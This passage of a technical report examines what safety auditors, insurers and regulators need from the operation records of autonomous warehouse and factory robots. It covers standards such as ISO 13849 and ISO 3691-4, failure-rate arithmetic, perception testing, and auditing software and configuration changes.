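# What safety auditors, insurers and regulators need from the operation records of autonomous robots

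## What do autonomous robots record, and who asks to see it?

Autonomous robots sense their surroundings and choose their own movements within limits that people set. Warehouses and factories use them to carry goods, pick orders and feed production lines, often in the same aisles as workers. The robots and the software that manages the fleet record what the sensors measured, which commands went to the motors, when a robot stopped and who intervened. Safety auditors, insurers and regulators all ask for some of this data, but for different reasons, and data that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

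### The machines

The industrial arm is the most familiar type. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 and more than 600,000 installed that year. The count follows the ISO definition, a manipulator "programmable in three or more axes", so it includes arms but not carts. A fixed arm traditionally works behind a fence and repeats a path an engineer programmed. A collaborative arm works within reach of people, so it either slows and stops as someone approaches or limits the force of any contact.

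Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) carry loads along fixed paths or inside fixed zones. Amazon installed 15,000 of them for the 2014 holiday season, according to FreightWaves' *What Amazon's first fully autonomous robot means for warehouse workers*, and for years kept its robots mostly apart from its staff. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) also runs on wheels, but it plans its own route through space it shares with people. The federation's separate count of professional service robots includes 117,000 transport and logistics machines shipped in 2025.

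AGVs and AMRs need different records. An investigator can compare an AGV's position with the path on the site drawing. An AMR plans its route as it moves, so unless a system recorded that route, nobody can check afterwards where the machine was heading or why.

Humanoid robots are still largely experimental in factories and warehouses, according to the market analyst Counterpoint Research, which put worldwide shipments above 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Warehouse logistics took only about 5% of the machines in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *Почему человекоподобные роботы плохо продаются*, an opinion piece by Южаков, a robot maker's chairman. The logistics company GXO plans trials of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid from 2027, and a rollout of up to 1,000 robots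 depends on those trials meeting agreed safety and performance targets (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). At least one humanoid, Agility Robotics' Digit, already works under a multi-year commercial contract, at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, where it has moved more than 100,000 totes (ekriti.gr, *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια*).

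### Two control systems, two sets of data

An AMR usually contains two separate control systems. The AI layer uses camera and laser data to work out where the robot is and what surrounds it, and then plans a path. The safety-rated system consists of a few sensors and a small industrial computer, and its main job is to stop the robot. NexCOBOT (2022), which sells robot controllers, draws the traditional AMR with a navigation controller on one side and a safety PLC (a programmable logic controller, the standard computer in factory automation) on the other. Beckhoff, another automation supplier, describes most AMR control platforms as a collection of separate systems, including one for safety. Both firms sell alternatives to this split, so they have some reason to exaggerate it, but documentation for other machines shows the same arrangement. Fraunhofer IML offers AGV navigation software as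 a supplement to the vehicle's existing controller, which still handles the emergency stop and the bumper stop. An ABB arm with the company's SafeMove safety controller will not run in automatic mode until someone has locked a safety configuration, the settings that determine how the safety functions behave.

The safety system on a wheeled robot typically uses a laser scanner to scan the floor area around the machine. An engineer defines a protective field in that area in advance, and may define several so that the active field changes with the robot's speed. When the scanner detects an object above a set size inside the active field for a set number of scans, it switches off a safety output and the robot stops. The scanner does not need to distinguish a person from a pallet.

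Safety functions, whose failure raises the risk of injury, are kept separate from navigation software because of how engineers prove that they work. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between AI perception, which is probabilistic, and industrial standards, which call for deterministic behaviour. The ISO 13849 standard grades a safety function by performance level, from a to e, according to how rarely it fails dangerously. An engineer can calculate that grade for a scanner, a controller and a pair of relays, but nobody has an accepted way to do so for a large neural network in a changing building. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article in EHS Today, goes further and argues for keeping the two separate as a matter of principle,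 so that the stop works even when the navigation software has misread the scene.

Navigation and safety software are commonly kept separate, but they don't have to be. NexCOBOT's product runs both on one safety-rated computer, and Huang and colleagues built a prototype meant to bring AI perception inside the safety function.

Cutting the power makes a robot arm or cart safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell in which certified equipment handled everything up to the stop command. The stop itself depended on the humanoid's balancing software, which ran on a computer with no safety rating, and the paper does not claim certification for that part. For such a robot, the AI layer's data becomes part of the evidence about the safety stop.

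The two systems keep different data because they do different jobs. The manual for a widely available safety scanner, SICK's *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI‑pro* (2023), is unusually specific about what the device records. Each time an object in the field switches off a safety output, the device stores ten scans. When its memory fills up, new scans overwrite the oldest ones, but the device keeps the position and time of the older detections. It also shows the date of the last configuration and a checksum, a short code computed from the settings that lets a technician check whether two configurations match.

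Restarting the scanner or loading a new configuration clears its event memory. The same manual lists a restart, or two seconds without power, as a remedy for several faults. A technician who gets a robot moving again after an accident could wipe the scans without meaning to, unless someone has already saved them to a file.

The AI layer can store far more, depending largely on what its developers chose to log. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording the sensors, behaviour state, controller variables and robot configuration over time so that engineers can replay a run. In a test described in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), another research system detected a worker at 1.5 m, selected a stop and logged a written rationale for it. Robots in commercial use often record less. Universal Robots arms produce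 information, warning and error messages, along with more detailed flight records. Mecademic's arms lose their most detailed event log at every reboot, according to the company's *Troubleshooting*.

Neither system necessarily records the most important case, in which the robot fails to detect a person. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes one such scenario for Amazon Robotics. A second robot passes in front of the first and blocks its laser for 67 milliseconds, about two sweeps, and a worker steps into the blind spot. Because no component has failed and no stop command goes out, a log of faults and stops would have no entry for the event.

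### Operation record, event data, governance record

The operation record is all the data that a robot or its fleet software keeps about how the robot runs. Event data is the part that covers the seconds around one event, such as a collision or a stop. A governance record lists, in time order, who authorised the robot to do what, under which rules and software version, what the robot decided, and who or what overrode it.

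*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar record for software agents, called a governance record. It holds the system's identity, the version of the rule applied, the verdict, the time, and a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of the message concerned. A robot's operation record needs to hold more, because people reassign robots, change their zones and restart them by hand.

The entries below come from an invented AMR that stops for a worker in a warehouse aisle.

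| Kind of record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Operation record | 14:32:07.0: AMR-17, autonomous mode, aisle 12, speed 1.4 m/s, task 8841, battery 63%, no faults. |
| Event data | 14:32:06.9: AI layer detects person ahead at 1.7 m, starts planning detour. 14:32:07.2: safety scanner detects object in protective field at 1.3 m, safety output off. 14:32:08.1: standstill, 0.6 m from object. |
| Governance record | 14:32:07: AMR-17, cleared for aisle 12 until 18:00 by supervisor S-04 under site rules version 9; software 5.2.1; safety configuration A41F. Safety scanner overrode planned detour. 14:33:40: operator O-22 checked aisle and released restart. |

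An engineer can establish from the event data that the scanner, not the AI layer, stopped the robot with 0.6 m to spare. The same data doesn't show whether the robot had permission to be in aisle 12, or whether someone had shrunk the protective field that morning. The governance record covers both, provided that somebody has the approved configuration to compare with A41F, but nobody could reconstruct the stopping distance from it. Some of its entries also come from outside the robot. No sensor on AMR-17 measured the supervisor's decision, so that entry depends on another system or a person having recorded it honestly.

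### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Auditors approve or reject robots. Some are in-house safety staff who decide whether a robot may start work on their site. Others work for a certification body, a company that assesses products against standards, or for a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to check products against legal requirements before sale. *Integrating Risk Assessment, Functional Safety Design, and System-level Validation* (2026), from the certification company Intertek, recommends assessing the whole system and measuring the stopping distance instead of estimating it, because the load and the floor both change it. According to EHS Today, the American standard ANSI R15.08 Part 2 now requires organisations that deploy warehouse robots to assess the risks of each site before installation.

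Insurers first decide whether to cover the robots and at what price. After an injury, often years later, they decide whether to pay, how much, and whether someone else should bear the cost. The second decision can be complicated because several parties may be to blame. For cases where a humanoid hurts a worker, Mondaq's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can't Ignore With Humanoid Robots* lists the facility operator, the manufacturer, and the integrator who tuned the robot's behaviour and routes.

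Regulators inspect workplaces and products and enforce the law. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep the workplace free from serious, recognised hazards. Ordinary operating data can help show that a hazard was recognised. For example, an employer whose robots logged forty emergency stops at the same blind corner in a month would struggle to claim that nobody knew about the corner.

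These purposes can conflict. Accident analysts in the tradition that *AUDITA* (2026) describes deliberately ask how and why an accident happened, and leave out who was at fault. Liability, insurance and regulatory decisions depend on who was at fault, and often on how much. *AUDITA* proposes one certified record for both uses, but people who expect a record to count against them have a reason to write less in it. Aviation has already faced this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that international rules bar the use of cockpit voice recordings outside accident investigation unless a competent authority finds that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to investigations.

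Operation records are only one source of evidence. Certification is a judgement that a robot or safety function meets a standard, and an incident report is a company's notice to an authority after a harmful event. Operation records accumulate all the time, even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

1. Was the robot designed to be safe?
2. Is it running as approved?
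3. What happened in this event?
4. How often does harm occur?

Operation records provide little evidence of whether an emergency stop meets its target failure rate, because dangerous failures should be very rare. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the controller stage has a calculated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 200 million hours. A thousand robots running day and night would log about 8.8 million hours a year. At that rate, the fleet would have one such failure in roughly 23 years on average, so a log with no such failures from a single warehouse is almost no evidence that the design meets its target. Auditors have to rely on design analysis, component data and tests.

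Records start to be useful for the second question, because someone can compare the current software version and configuration checksum with the approved ones. But the AI's performance can decline even when these match. In another of Negri's scenarios, which uses illustrative numbers, the warehouse lighting changes colour and the AI's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm.

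Answering the third question well can also leave the first one open. In 2018 a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to EHS Today, the robot did exactly what its designers intended, but the safety system had never taken account of what the robot was carrying. Even perfect event data would have shown a machine working normally, because the gap was in the risk assessment.

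Answering the fourth question requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, the amount of activity during which harm could have occurred, such as robot-hours near people. Companies tend to publish the measure that suits sales. Digit's 100,000 totes are real work, but an insurer pricing injury risk would want to know how many hours the robot spent within reach of a worker, which a tote count doesn't show.

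## What must a safety assessor see before a robot is approved?

A new robot has no operation record, so the assessor relies on a file that the maker compiles during development. The maker assesses the risks, lists the safety functions, sets a required performance level for each one, calculates whether the design reaches it, tests the finished machine and writes the instructions for use. The buyer then adds an assessment of the site where the robot will run.

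### Which standard covers which machine

Some of the standards behind the file apply to all machinery, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment and ISO 13849 on the control systems that carry out safety functions. Others cover a single type of machine. Under the standard for driverless industrial trucks, the machine-specific rules take precedence wherever they differ from the general ones (ISO, 2023).

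| Machine | Standard | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218-1:2025 | The arm itself |
| Arm installed for a job | ISO 10218-2:2025 | The arm together with its tools and work cell |
| AGV or AMR | ISO 3691-4:2023 | The vehicle, its control system and the zones it runs in |
| Industrial mobile robot in the United States | ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Part 1 (2020) for makers, part 2 (2023) for applications and fleets, part 3 (2026) for users |
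| Robot that must balance to stay upright | ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft |

ISO 10218 has two parts because ISO (2025) treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine. The hazard depends on the tool the arm holds, such as a suction cup or a knife, so whoever fits the tool has to assess the result. The American series also covers the robot from factory to workplace. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, reaffirmed part 1 in 2026 without technical changes, so the requirements for makers date from 2020.

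An assessor also has to know what a standard leaves out. ISO 3691-4 does not apply to remotely controlled trucks or to trucks in public areas, and it does not cover the extra hazards of freezers or of inherently dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The bear repellent in the New Jersey accident was arguably such a load. Even if a robot met every clause of the standard, the site's own risk assessment could still have to cover that hazard.

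### From hazards to performance levels

Under ISO 12100, the maker lists what could hurt someone over the robot's whole life, including during maintenance and foreseeable misuse. For a mobile robot, Intertek includes blind corners, approach speed and entrapment in tight spaces among the things to examine. The maker should remove a hazard by design if possible, guard against it if not, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains.

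The maker defines a safety function for each risk the control system has to reduce. A usable definition gives the trigger, the response and the condition for restarting. In Ding and colleagues' humanoid test cell, for example, if someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill and not move again until a person acknowledges the event by hand.

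The number of safety functions varies a lot between robots. The Danish robot maker MiR (2023) announced that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, had certified 13 on two of its autonomous mobile robots. Mantis Robotics (2026) advertises 47 on a fixed arm, which it compares with 17 on the most commonly deployed robots. These counts are poor measures of safety, because a maker can count one stop with three triggers as one function or three.

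ISO 13849 bases the required performance level on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Serious injury and frequent exposure lead to level d if a worker could usually avoid the contact, and to level e if not. The maximum failure rate for level e is a tenth of the maximum for level d, so an optimistic view of how quickly workers move can justify a much less reliable design. Makers of driverless trucks have less room for such judgements. ISO 3691-4, the standard for those trucks, sets performance levels for functions such as detecting people and braking, according to Pilz, a supplier of safety equipment (*Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published*, 2023).

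### The design calculation

Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. Level d, the usual target for collaborative robots, ranges from one dangerous failure per 10 million hours to just under one per million hours, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026).

Ding and colleagues explain the inputs to the calculation. The category describes the structure of the system, chiefly whether a second channel can still stop the machine when the first one fails. The mean time to dangerous failure comes from component data. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system itself detects. The designer also has to show that one cause, such as a power surge, is unlikely to disable both channels.

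Ding and colleagues use a Siemens emergency stop as a reference. It has three stages, and the designer adds up their failure rates. The table gives the rates per billion hours under ISO 13849 and under IEC 62061, a parallel standard.

| Stage | ISO 13849 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency-stop device | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Evaluation: safety controller and its input and output modules | 5.00 | 5.00 |
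| Reaction: two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | 7.35 | 12.4 |

Both totals reach level e, but the same two contactors (heavy-duty relays) come out five times worse under IEC 62061, probably in large part because that calculation assumes that 10% of failures affect both channels at once. Both totals are calculated rather than measured, so an assessor who reads "7.35 per billion hours" has to check the inputs: whether the parts listed are the parts installed, whether the second channel is independent, and how often the designer expected the contactors to switch, since switching wears them out.

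The rate covers only component failures. If an engineer draws a protective field 20 cm too short, the robot can hit a worker even when every component works correctly, so the tests have to catch that kind of error.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The Siemens calculation works because cutting the power leaves the machine in a safe state. Ding and colleagues' humanoid, a Unitree G1, would fall if its power were cut, so they had no contactors to put in the reaction row of the table. The robot's onboard computer and balancing software take the contactors' place, and nobody has established a failure rate for either.

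The missing figure also affects other parts of the file. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as S = K × T + C. K is a fixed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. The G1's mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walks roughly 1.8 m in that time, and the whole cell measures 3 m by 1.5 m.

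Even 1.1 seconds looks slightly low. The published terms add up to 1.1 seconds only if the wireless delay is the measured one, at most 39 milliseconds. The system allows 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, and with that delay the total is almost 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 m. Braking harder may not help, because an abrupt stop can topple the robot, and a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step first.

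Ding and colleagues also interrupted communication with the G1 in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill in all 12 trials. That is encouraging for a prototype, but 12 trials are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the robot would topple in up to 22% of such events.

No published ISO standard covers industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether on legs or wheels. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the driverless-truck standard excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial sites. In mid-2026 ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, which would cover these robots, as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which the text can still change substantially. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026)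 reports the timetable from Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3. The project won approval in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aims to publish the standard in May 2028.

The draft covers only the robot and leaves its integration into a workplace to a second part. Work on a European version, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January 2026. ISO is also drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots that are neither driverless trucks nor balancing machines. Until these standards are published, an assessor can use established methods to approve the equipment around a humanoid, but has no agreed method for approving the humanoid's stop.

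### How Amazon tested what Proteus can see

Proteus, Amazon's first fully autonomous mobile robot, works among warehouse staff. The most detailed account of its perception tests comes from Fennec Engineering, which sells safety software and automated test cells and has Amazon as a customer.

TÜV Rheinland approved the test scenarios in advance, according to Fennec Engineering's *Things that never happen keep happening* (2026). Advance approval matters because a maker who writes the plan after seeing some results can leave out the tests that the robot fails. Engineers placed standardised test objects at fixed positions around the robot and moved objects into its path while it was driving. They repeated tests under changed lighting, with flashing beacons and with dirt in front of the sensors. Some of these tests also needed a comparison run without the disturbance.

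Some test plans contained more than 60 tests, with dozens of repetitions at each test point. An engineer then spent about two weeks compiling a report of more than 200 pages. After every change to the firmware, the detection software or the hardware, the team had to repeat the whole suite or work out which tests the change affected.

Fennec also says that in the manual tests, the engineer holding the test object stood in the robot's field of view and positioned the object by eye, so the robot could have been reacting to the engineer. Fennec's automated cells remove the engineer and finish a full round in three days, but Fennec has an obvious interest in making the manual method look bad.

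Assessors read some parts of the file much more closely than others. In Fennec Engineering's *How a T2-qualified toolset makes certification assessment more efficient and focused* (2026), TÜV Rheinland's staff go through the safety requirements and the safety concept line by line but only spot-check the reports on the source code. They hold working meetings and keep a list of open items. Fennec says the review typically takes six weeks for a comparable programme.

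None of this comes from an independent source. Demaitre (2026) reports in *Fennec Engineering earns T2 qualification for Advanced Safety Acceleration Platform* that Amazon Robotics has used Fennec's software since 2021 and that TÜV Rheinland has certified the software itself. According to Fennec Engineering's *$30M+ in cost avoidance and deployment six months sooner* (2026), the underlying system began inside Amazon's robotics organisation.

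Mikell Taylor, who led Amazon's programme, told a 2022 conference that Proteus complies with R15.08 and calculates a "safety bubble" around itself, Robotics 24/7 reported. The planning software takes the size of the bubble into account and favours routes that are unlikely to bring anything inside it. This supports the general picture of the design, but neither Taylor's talk as reported nor the Fennec papers give a detection rate, a number of misses or a stopping distance.

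The number of repetitions limits what the tests can prove. If a robot detects the object 30 times out of 30 at one test point, the true miss rate there could still be nearly 10%. Assessors accept such results because they also know how a laser scanner works. If it detects a test cylinder at 2 m and 3 m, they have good physical reasons to expect it to detect the cylinder at 2.5 m. The tests check that understanding, and the failure rate comes from the design calculation.

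### The instructions for use

A test result holds only for the conditions of the test, and the maker states those conditions in the instructions. ISO 3691-4 requires a handbook with sections on the floor, the power supply, maintenance, and modifications to the truck. An annex adds binding requirements for preparing the operating zones. R15.08 part 1 also requires the maker to document a specified operating environment, and it is based mainly on the assumption that people near the robots have been trained.

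Assessors should treat these pages as part of the safety case. If a maker measured a robot's stopping distance only on dry concrete with a 300 kg load, its stopping distance on a wet loading dock is still unmeasured, even though the robot is certified.

### Can field data replace the tests?

A maker with robots already in service may instead offer a record of T hours of operation without a dangerous failure. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T.

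Level d allows at most 1 dangerous failure in a million hours, so the maker needs 3 million hours of operation without one to show that a robot meets it. A fleet of 500 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates that in one year. The same fleet would need ten years to show a rate below 1 in 10 million hours, the threshold for level e, and about 136 years to confirm the Siemens total of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. These times assume no dangerous failures. A single one raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/T to about 4.7/T, where T is the fleet's total operating hours.

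Field trials are usually much smaller. For the AI-driven AMR framework that Negri presented, Amazon Robotics plans a 30-day pilot with 10 robots, then a six-month trial with 120. If the robots ran around the clock, the pilot would produce 7,200 robot-hours and the longer trial about 526,000. Even with no dangerous failures in the longer trial, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.7 in a million per hour, almost six times the maximum for level d. Negri does not offer the trials as proof of a failure rate.

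Large operators can collect hours much faster. Ten thousand identical robots running continuously would pass 3 million hours in under two weeks. The content of those hours raises harder problems than their number.

After a software change, hours run on the old version count only if the change could not have affected the safety function. Fennec describes release cycles of a month or a quarter. The fleet of 500 collects 250,000 hours in a month, so if each monthly release changed the detection software, the bound would never fall below 12 in a million. Makers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the safety controller separate and rarely changing it. How they prove that a particular change is harmless is a question for after approval.

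Undetected failures are more serious because they make the robot look safer than it is. If a scanner stops detecting objects on its left, the fault does no harm and the log shows normal operation until someone approaches from that side. If the records capture only a fraction p of dangerous failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after T hours with no recorded failure rises from 3/T to 3/(pT). At p = 10%, 3 million hours without a recorded failure give the same bound as 300,000 hours with complete records. Assessors cannot estimate p from the log alone, because the missed failures left no entries.

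Rare demands weaken the inference in a similar way. The stop function acts only when someone enters the protective field, so the number of these demands can matter more than the number of hours. Suppose someone enters the field once every 100 robot-hours on a quiet site. Three million hours then contain 30,000 demands, and if the robot missed no one, the assessor can put the miss rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. That means at most one miss in a million hours on that site, just within the maximum for level d. On a busy site where people enter the field ten times an hour, the same robot with the same miss rate could miss someone every 1,000 hours.

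The demands also have to represent the situations being assessed. Thirty thousand encounters with workers walking upright down an aisle provide little evidence about how the robot will respond to someone kneeling to pick up a dropped box.

Field data is better for checking the assumptions in the design calculation. Ding and colleagues note that the failure time of a contactor depends on its rated number of switching cycles. If a designer assumed 10 stops a day and the operation record from a pilot deployment shows 200, the contactor will wear out much sooner than calculated. An assessor can find this discrepancy in a week, without waiting for a part to fail.

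### Machine learning inside the safety function

The file relies on assumptions that don't hold for machine learning. Negri lists three in the classical standards: that engineers can fully specify a machine's behaviour at design time, that they can list its possible faults, and that they validate the machine once. A safety scanner comes close to meeting them. Its specification can be as simple as "stop for any object larger than 7 cm in this area". A neural network that recognises people in camera images can't be specified as completely, because nobody can write a full definition of what a person looks like.

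The usual inspection methods are also poorly suited to deep-learning models. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) argues that neither code review nor traditional safety assurance can be applied to them. A network's source code shows how it multiplies numbers, but its behaviour depends on millions of trained values. Spot-checking source-code reports would therefore tell Proteus's assessors very little about a learned detector.

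The failure-rate calculation does not fit either, because a network can miss a worker without any part failing. In one of Negri's scenarios, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the training data. A second channel running the same network would probably miss them too, so redundancy adds much less than it does with two contactors. An assessor also cannot safely assume that the network works between test points, because a network that detects a person at 2 m and at 3 m may still fail at 2.5 m if the background changes.

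Some of these failures show up only when the whole system runs. In another of Negri's scenarios, no component is faulty, but a site runs 50 robots instead of the 20 its designers planned for, and the perception delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 m/s, each robot travels an extra 32 cm before it reacts.

The proposed remedies mostly add monitoring. Negri's framework sets a target of at least 98% hazard detection over 50,000 test scenarios. It also adds a supervisor, a separate layer that slows the robot to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds when inputs look unfamiliar or a sensor degrades. Both targets are loose compared with the rest of the file. A robot could miss 1,000 of the 50,000 scenarios and pass, and at 2 m/s it could travel almost 4 m before it has slowed down. A detection percentage and an hourly failure rate measure different things, but if someone stepped in front of the robot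 once an hour and detection failed 2% of the time, the robot would miss a person about every 50 hours, while Level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to predict a region that should contain the person's next movements with a probability the engineer chooses. The robot avoids the whole region. The guarantee holds only when new situations resemble the calibration data, so the framework also includes a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The paper calls the framework certifiable, but an assessor would still have to convert the probability attached to predictions into a dangerous failure rate per hour, which is difficult because errors in successive camera frames are closely related.

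Standards bodies have started on the problem. As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. Negri matches it to monitoring, redundancy and a degraded mode, in which the robot runs more slowly and cautiously when something looks wrong. In March 2026, Negri expected its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to appear that year. In June, a Fennec executive told Demaitre that the company was already looking to TS 22440 for guidance. EU law has its own conformity rules for machine-learning safety components.

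For now most makers keep learned perception out of the safety function, as EHS Today's opinion article recommends. Ding and colleagues, for example, ran an obstacle stop based on the humanoid's own laser sensor but left it out of their safety argument because they could not establish its performance level. Proteus's route planner is similar. It reduces how often the robot needs its safety stop, but the stop still has to work without it. An assessor can approve such a robot based on the stop alone. The software that keeps it away from people for most of the day then gets much less scrutiny, even though it largely determines how often the stop is needed.

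## What must auditors see once the robot is working and changing?

The maker's file and the buyer's risk assessment cover one robot, with one set of software and settings, at one site. If the robot or the site changes, that evidence may no longer apply, even if every component still works.

A small change in speed or floor surface can leave a robot's protective field too short. Suppose an AMR drives at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 m/s every second. It needs 1.08 m to stop. If a supervisor raises the speed by a quarter, to 1.5 m/s, to clear a backlog, the stopping distance grows by almost half, to 1.58 m. A protective field that only just covered the old distance would now be half a metre too short. Moving the robot to a warehouse with a smoother floor can have a similar effect. If it slows by only 0.7 m/s every second there, it needs about 1.4 m to stop even at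 the old speed.

### What the audit compares

An operational audit compares the robot and site as they are today with the state that someone approved.

| Evidence | What the auditor compares | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model versions | The versions on each robot with the approved release | An update reached only part of the fleet, or nobody approved it |
| Safety configuration | The checksum in the scanner and safety controller with the one in the approval file | Someone changed a field, a speed limit or a muting rule |
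| Map and zones | The current fleet map with the map in the site's risk assessment | Robots drive where nobody has assessed the hazards |
| Muted or bypassed protections | Each episode with its permit, reason and end time | A temporary bypass has become permanent |
| Inspection and training | Dates and names with the schedule in the instructions | Brakes have worn, a scanner has moved, or new staff have had no training |
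| Protective stops and near misses | The rate per robot-hour with the rate soon after approval | Traffic, layout or detection has changed |

Auditors should read software versions from the robots themselves as well as from the fleet software. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will help when it takes effect on 20 January 2027. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, provide that information at any time in an accessible form, and collect evidence of software changes. A learned model needs its own identifier, because a developer can replace the model file without changing the rest of the program.

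The auditor also has to pick robots from the floor and look for their release records, which will reveal any unapproved updates. A second check has to start from a release record and cover every robot that should have received the update, because some may still run old software, for example if they were in the repair shop that day.

A checksum shows that two configurations differ, but not by how much. Widening a field by a centimetre and deleting it both change the checksum, so the auditor also needs the configuration files. A matching checksum doesn't show whether someone has knocked a scanner out of alignment. Where applicable, the Machinery Regulation requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, and an auditor can ask staff to put a test object in the robot's path and watch what happens.

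Repairs can cause similar problems. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) gives the example of a garage that disturbs a self-driving car's sensors while fixing a flat tyre. If an AMR works out its speed by counting wheel turns, and a technician fits wheels 5% larger than the originals, it will drive 5% faster than its log shows. The auditor would find this error only by comparing the maintenance record with the parts list.

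Zone edits are easy to miss because they are often made in the fleet software and leave the scanner's checksum unchanged. An AGV accident in 2019 followed a zone change.

Muting, which the approved design may allow, automatically suspends a protection for a defined purpose, such as letting a pallet through a light curtain. In a bypass, a person disables the protection, often to finish a repair. The auditor wants to know how long each bypass lasted and whether the robot moved near people during it.

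Protective stops are harder to interpret. If a site's rate falls from five stops per 100 robot-hours to one, workers may have learned to keep clear, or someone may have shrunk the protective field. The auditor can tell which by checking the configuration history. Near-miss reports depend on people's willingness to write them. Falco and colleagues say there is good evidence that reporting and acting on near misses improves safety, but a month without reports proves little about safety if a supervisor has just disciplined someone for filing one.

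### One model update, from request to release

In a hypothetical example, a site has 40 AMRs whose navigation model mistakes reflections on shrink-wrapped pallets for obstacles, so the robots keep stopping when nothing is in the way. The site asks the maker for a better model. The safety scanner and its settings will stay the same.

| Step | Evidence it should leave | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The problem, the robots concerned and their current version | Site operations manager |
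| Impact analysis | Every function the model can influence, and the reasons for treating the safety stop as unaffected | Maker's functional safety engineer |
| Build and test | A digest of the model file, the training-data version, and results for the old and new models on the same tests | Maker's test lead |
| Site review | A revised risk assessment, or written reasons why the existing one still holds | Site safety manager |
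| Trial | Stops, near misses and manual overrides on a few robots, with hours of operation | Site safety manager |
| Release | The time, the version read back from each robot, and the old version kept ready for a return | Fleet administrator, after the safety manager authorises it |

The test report needs to list missed people and false alarms separately. Suppose the old model missed 40 people in a test set and raised 600 false alarms, while the new one misses 55 people and raises 200. Total errors fall from 640 to 255, so a single accuracy score would show a large improvement even though the new model is worse at detecting people. The safety scanner should still detect the people the model misses, but it will have to do so more often.

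That is why the trial measures protective stops even though nobody changed the safety function. Four robots running 16 hours a day for a week collect 448 hours. At the old rate of two stops per 100 hours, the site would expect about nine stops. A count of 18 would be strong evidence that the rate had changed, since chance alone would produce 18 or more in only about one week in 200. Chance would produce 12 or more in about one week in five. The trial can therefore detect a doubling of the rate but would probably miss a rise of a third, so the safety manager should keep monitoring the rate after release.

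Much of the maker's evidence can come from automated build systems. According to van der Zwaan (2026), who works for a vendor in this market, the compiler-testing company Solid Sands, these systems can rerun tests whenever a tool or setting changes and tie the results to a particular software build. He says this can help keep an existing safety case up to date and identify deviations that need analysis. However, a build system can't show whether the tests resemble conditions in the warehouse.

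An approval signature is useful only if the signer could have refused. If the same engineer requests, tests and releases the model, the three signatures record only one person's judgment. An update can also bypass approval when the maker sends it over the network and the site never opens a request. Auditors can find these updates by listing every version change on the robots and checking each one for a matching approval.

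### When a change needs a new assessment

Most changes need a review, and a few need a new conformity assessment. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry association FME, distinguishes between repair and maintenance, non-substantial modifications, substantial modifications and digital modifications.

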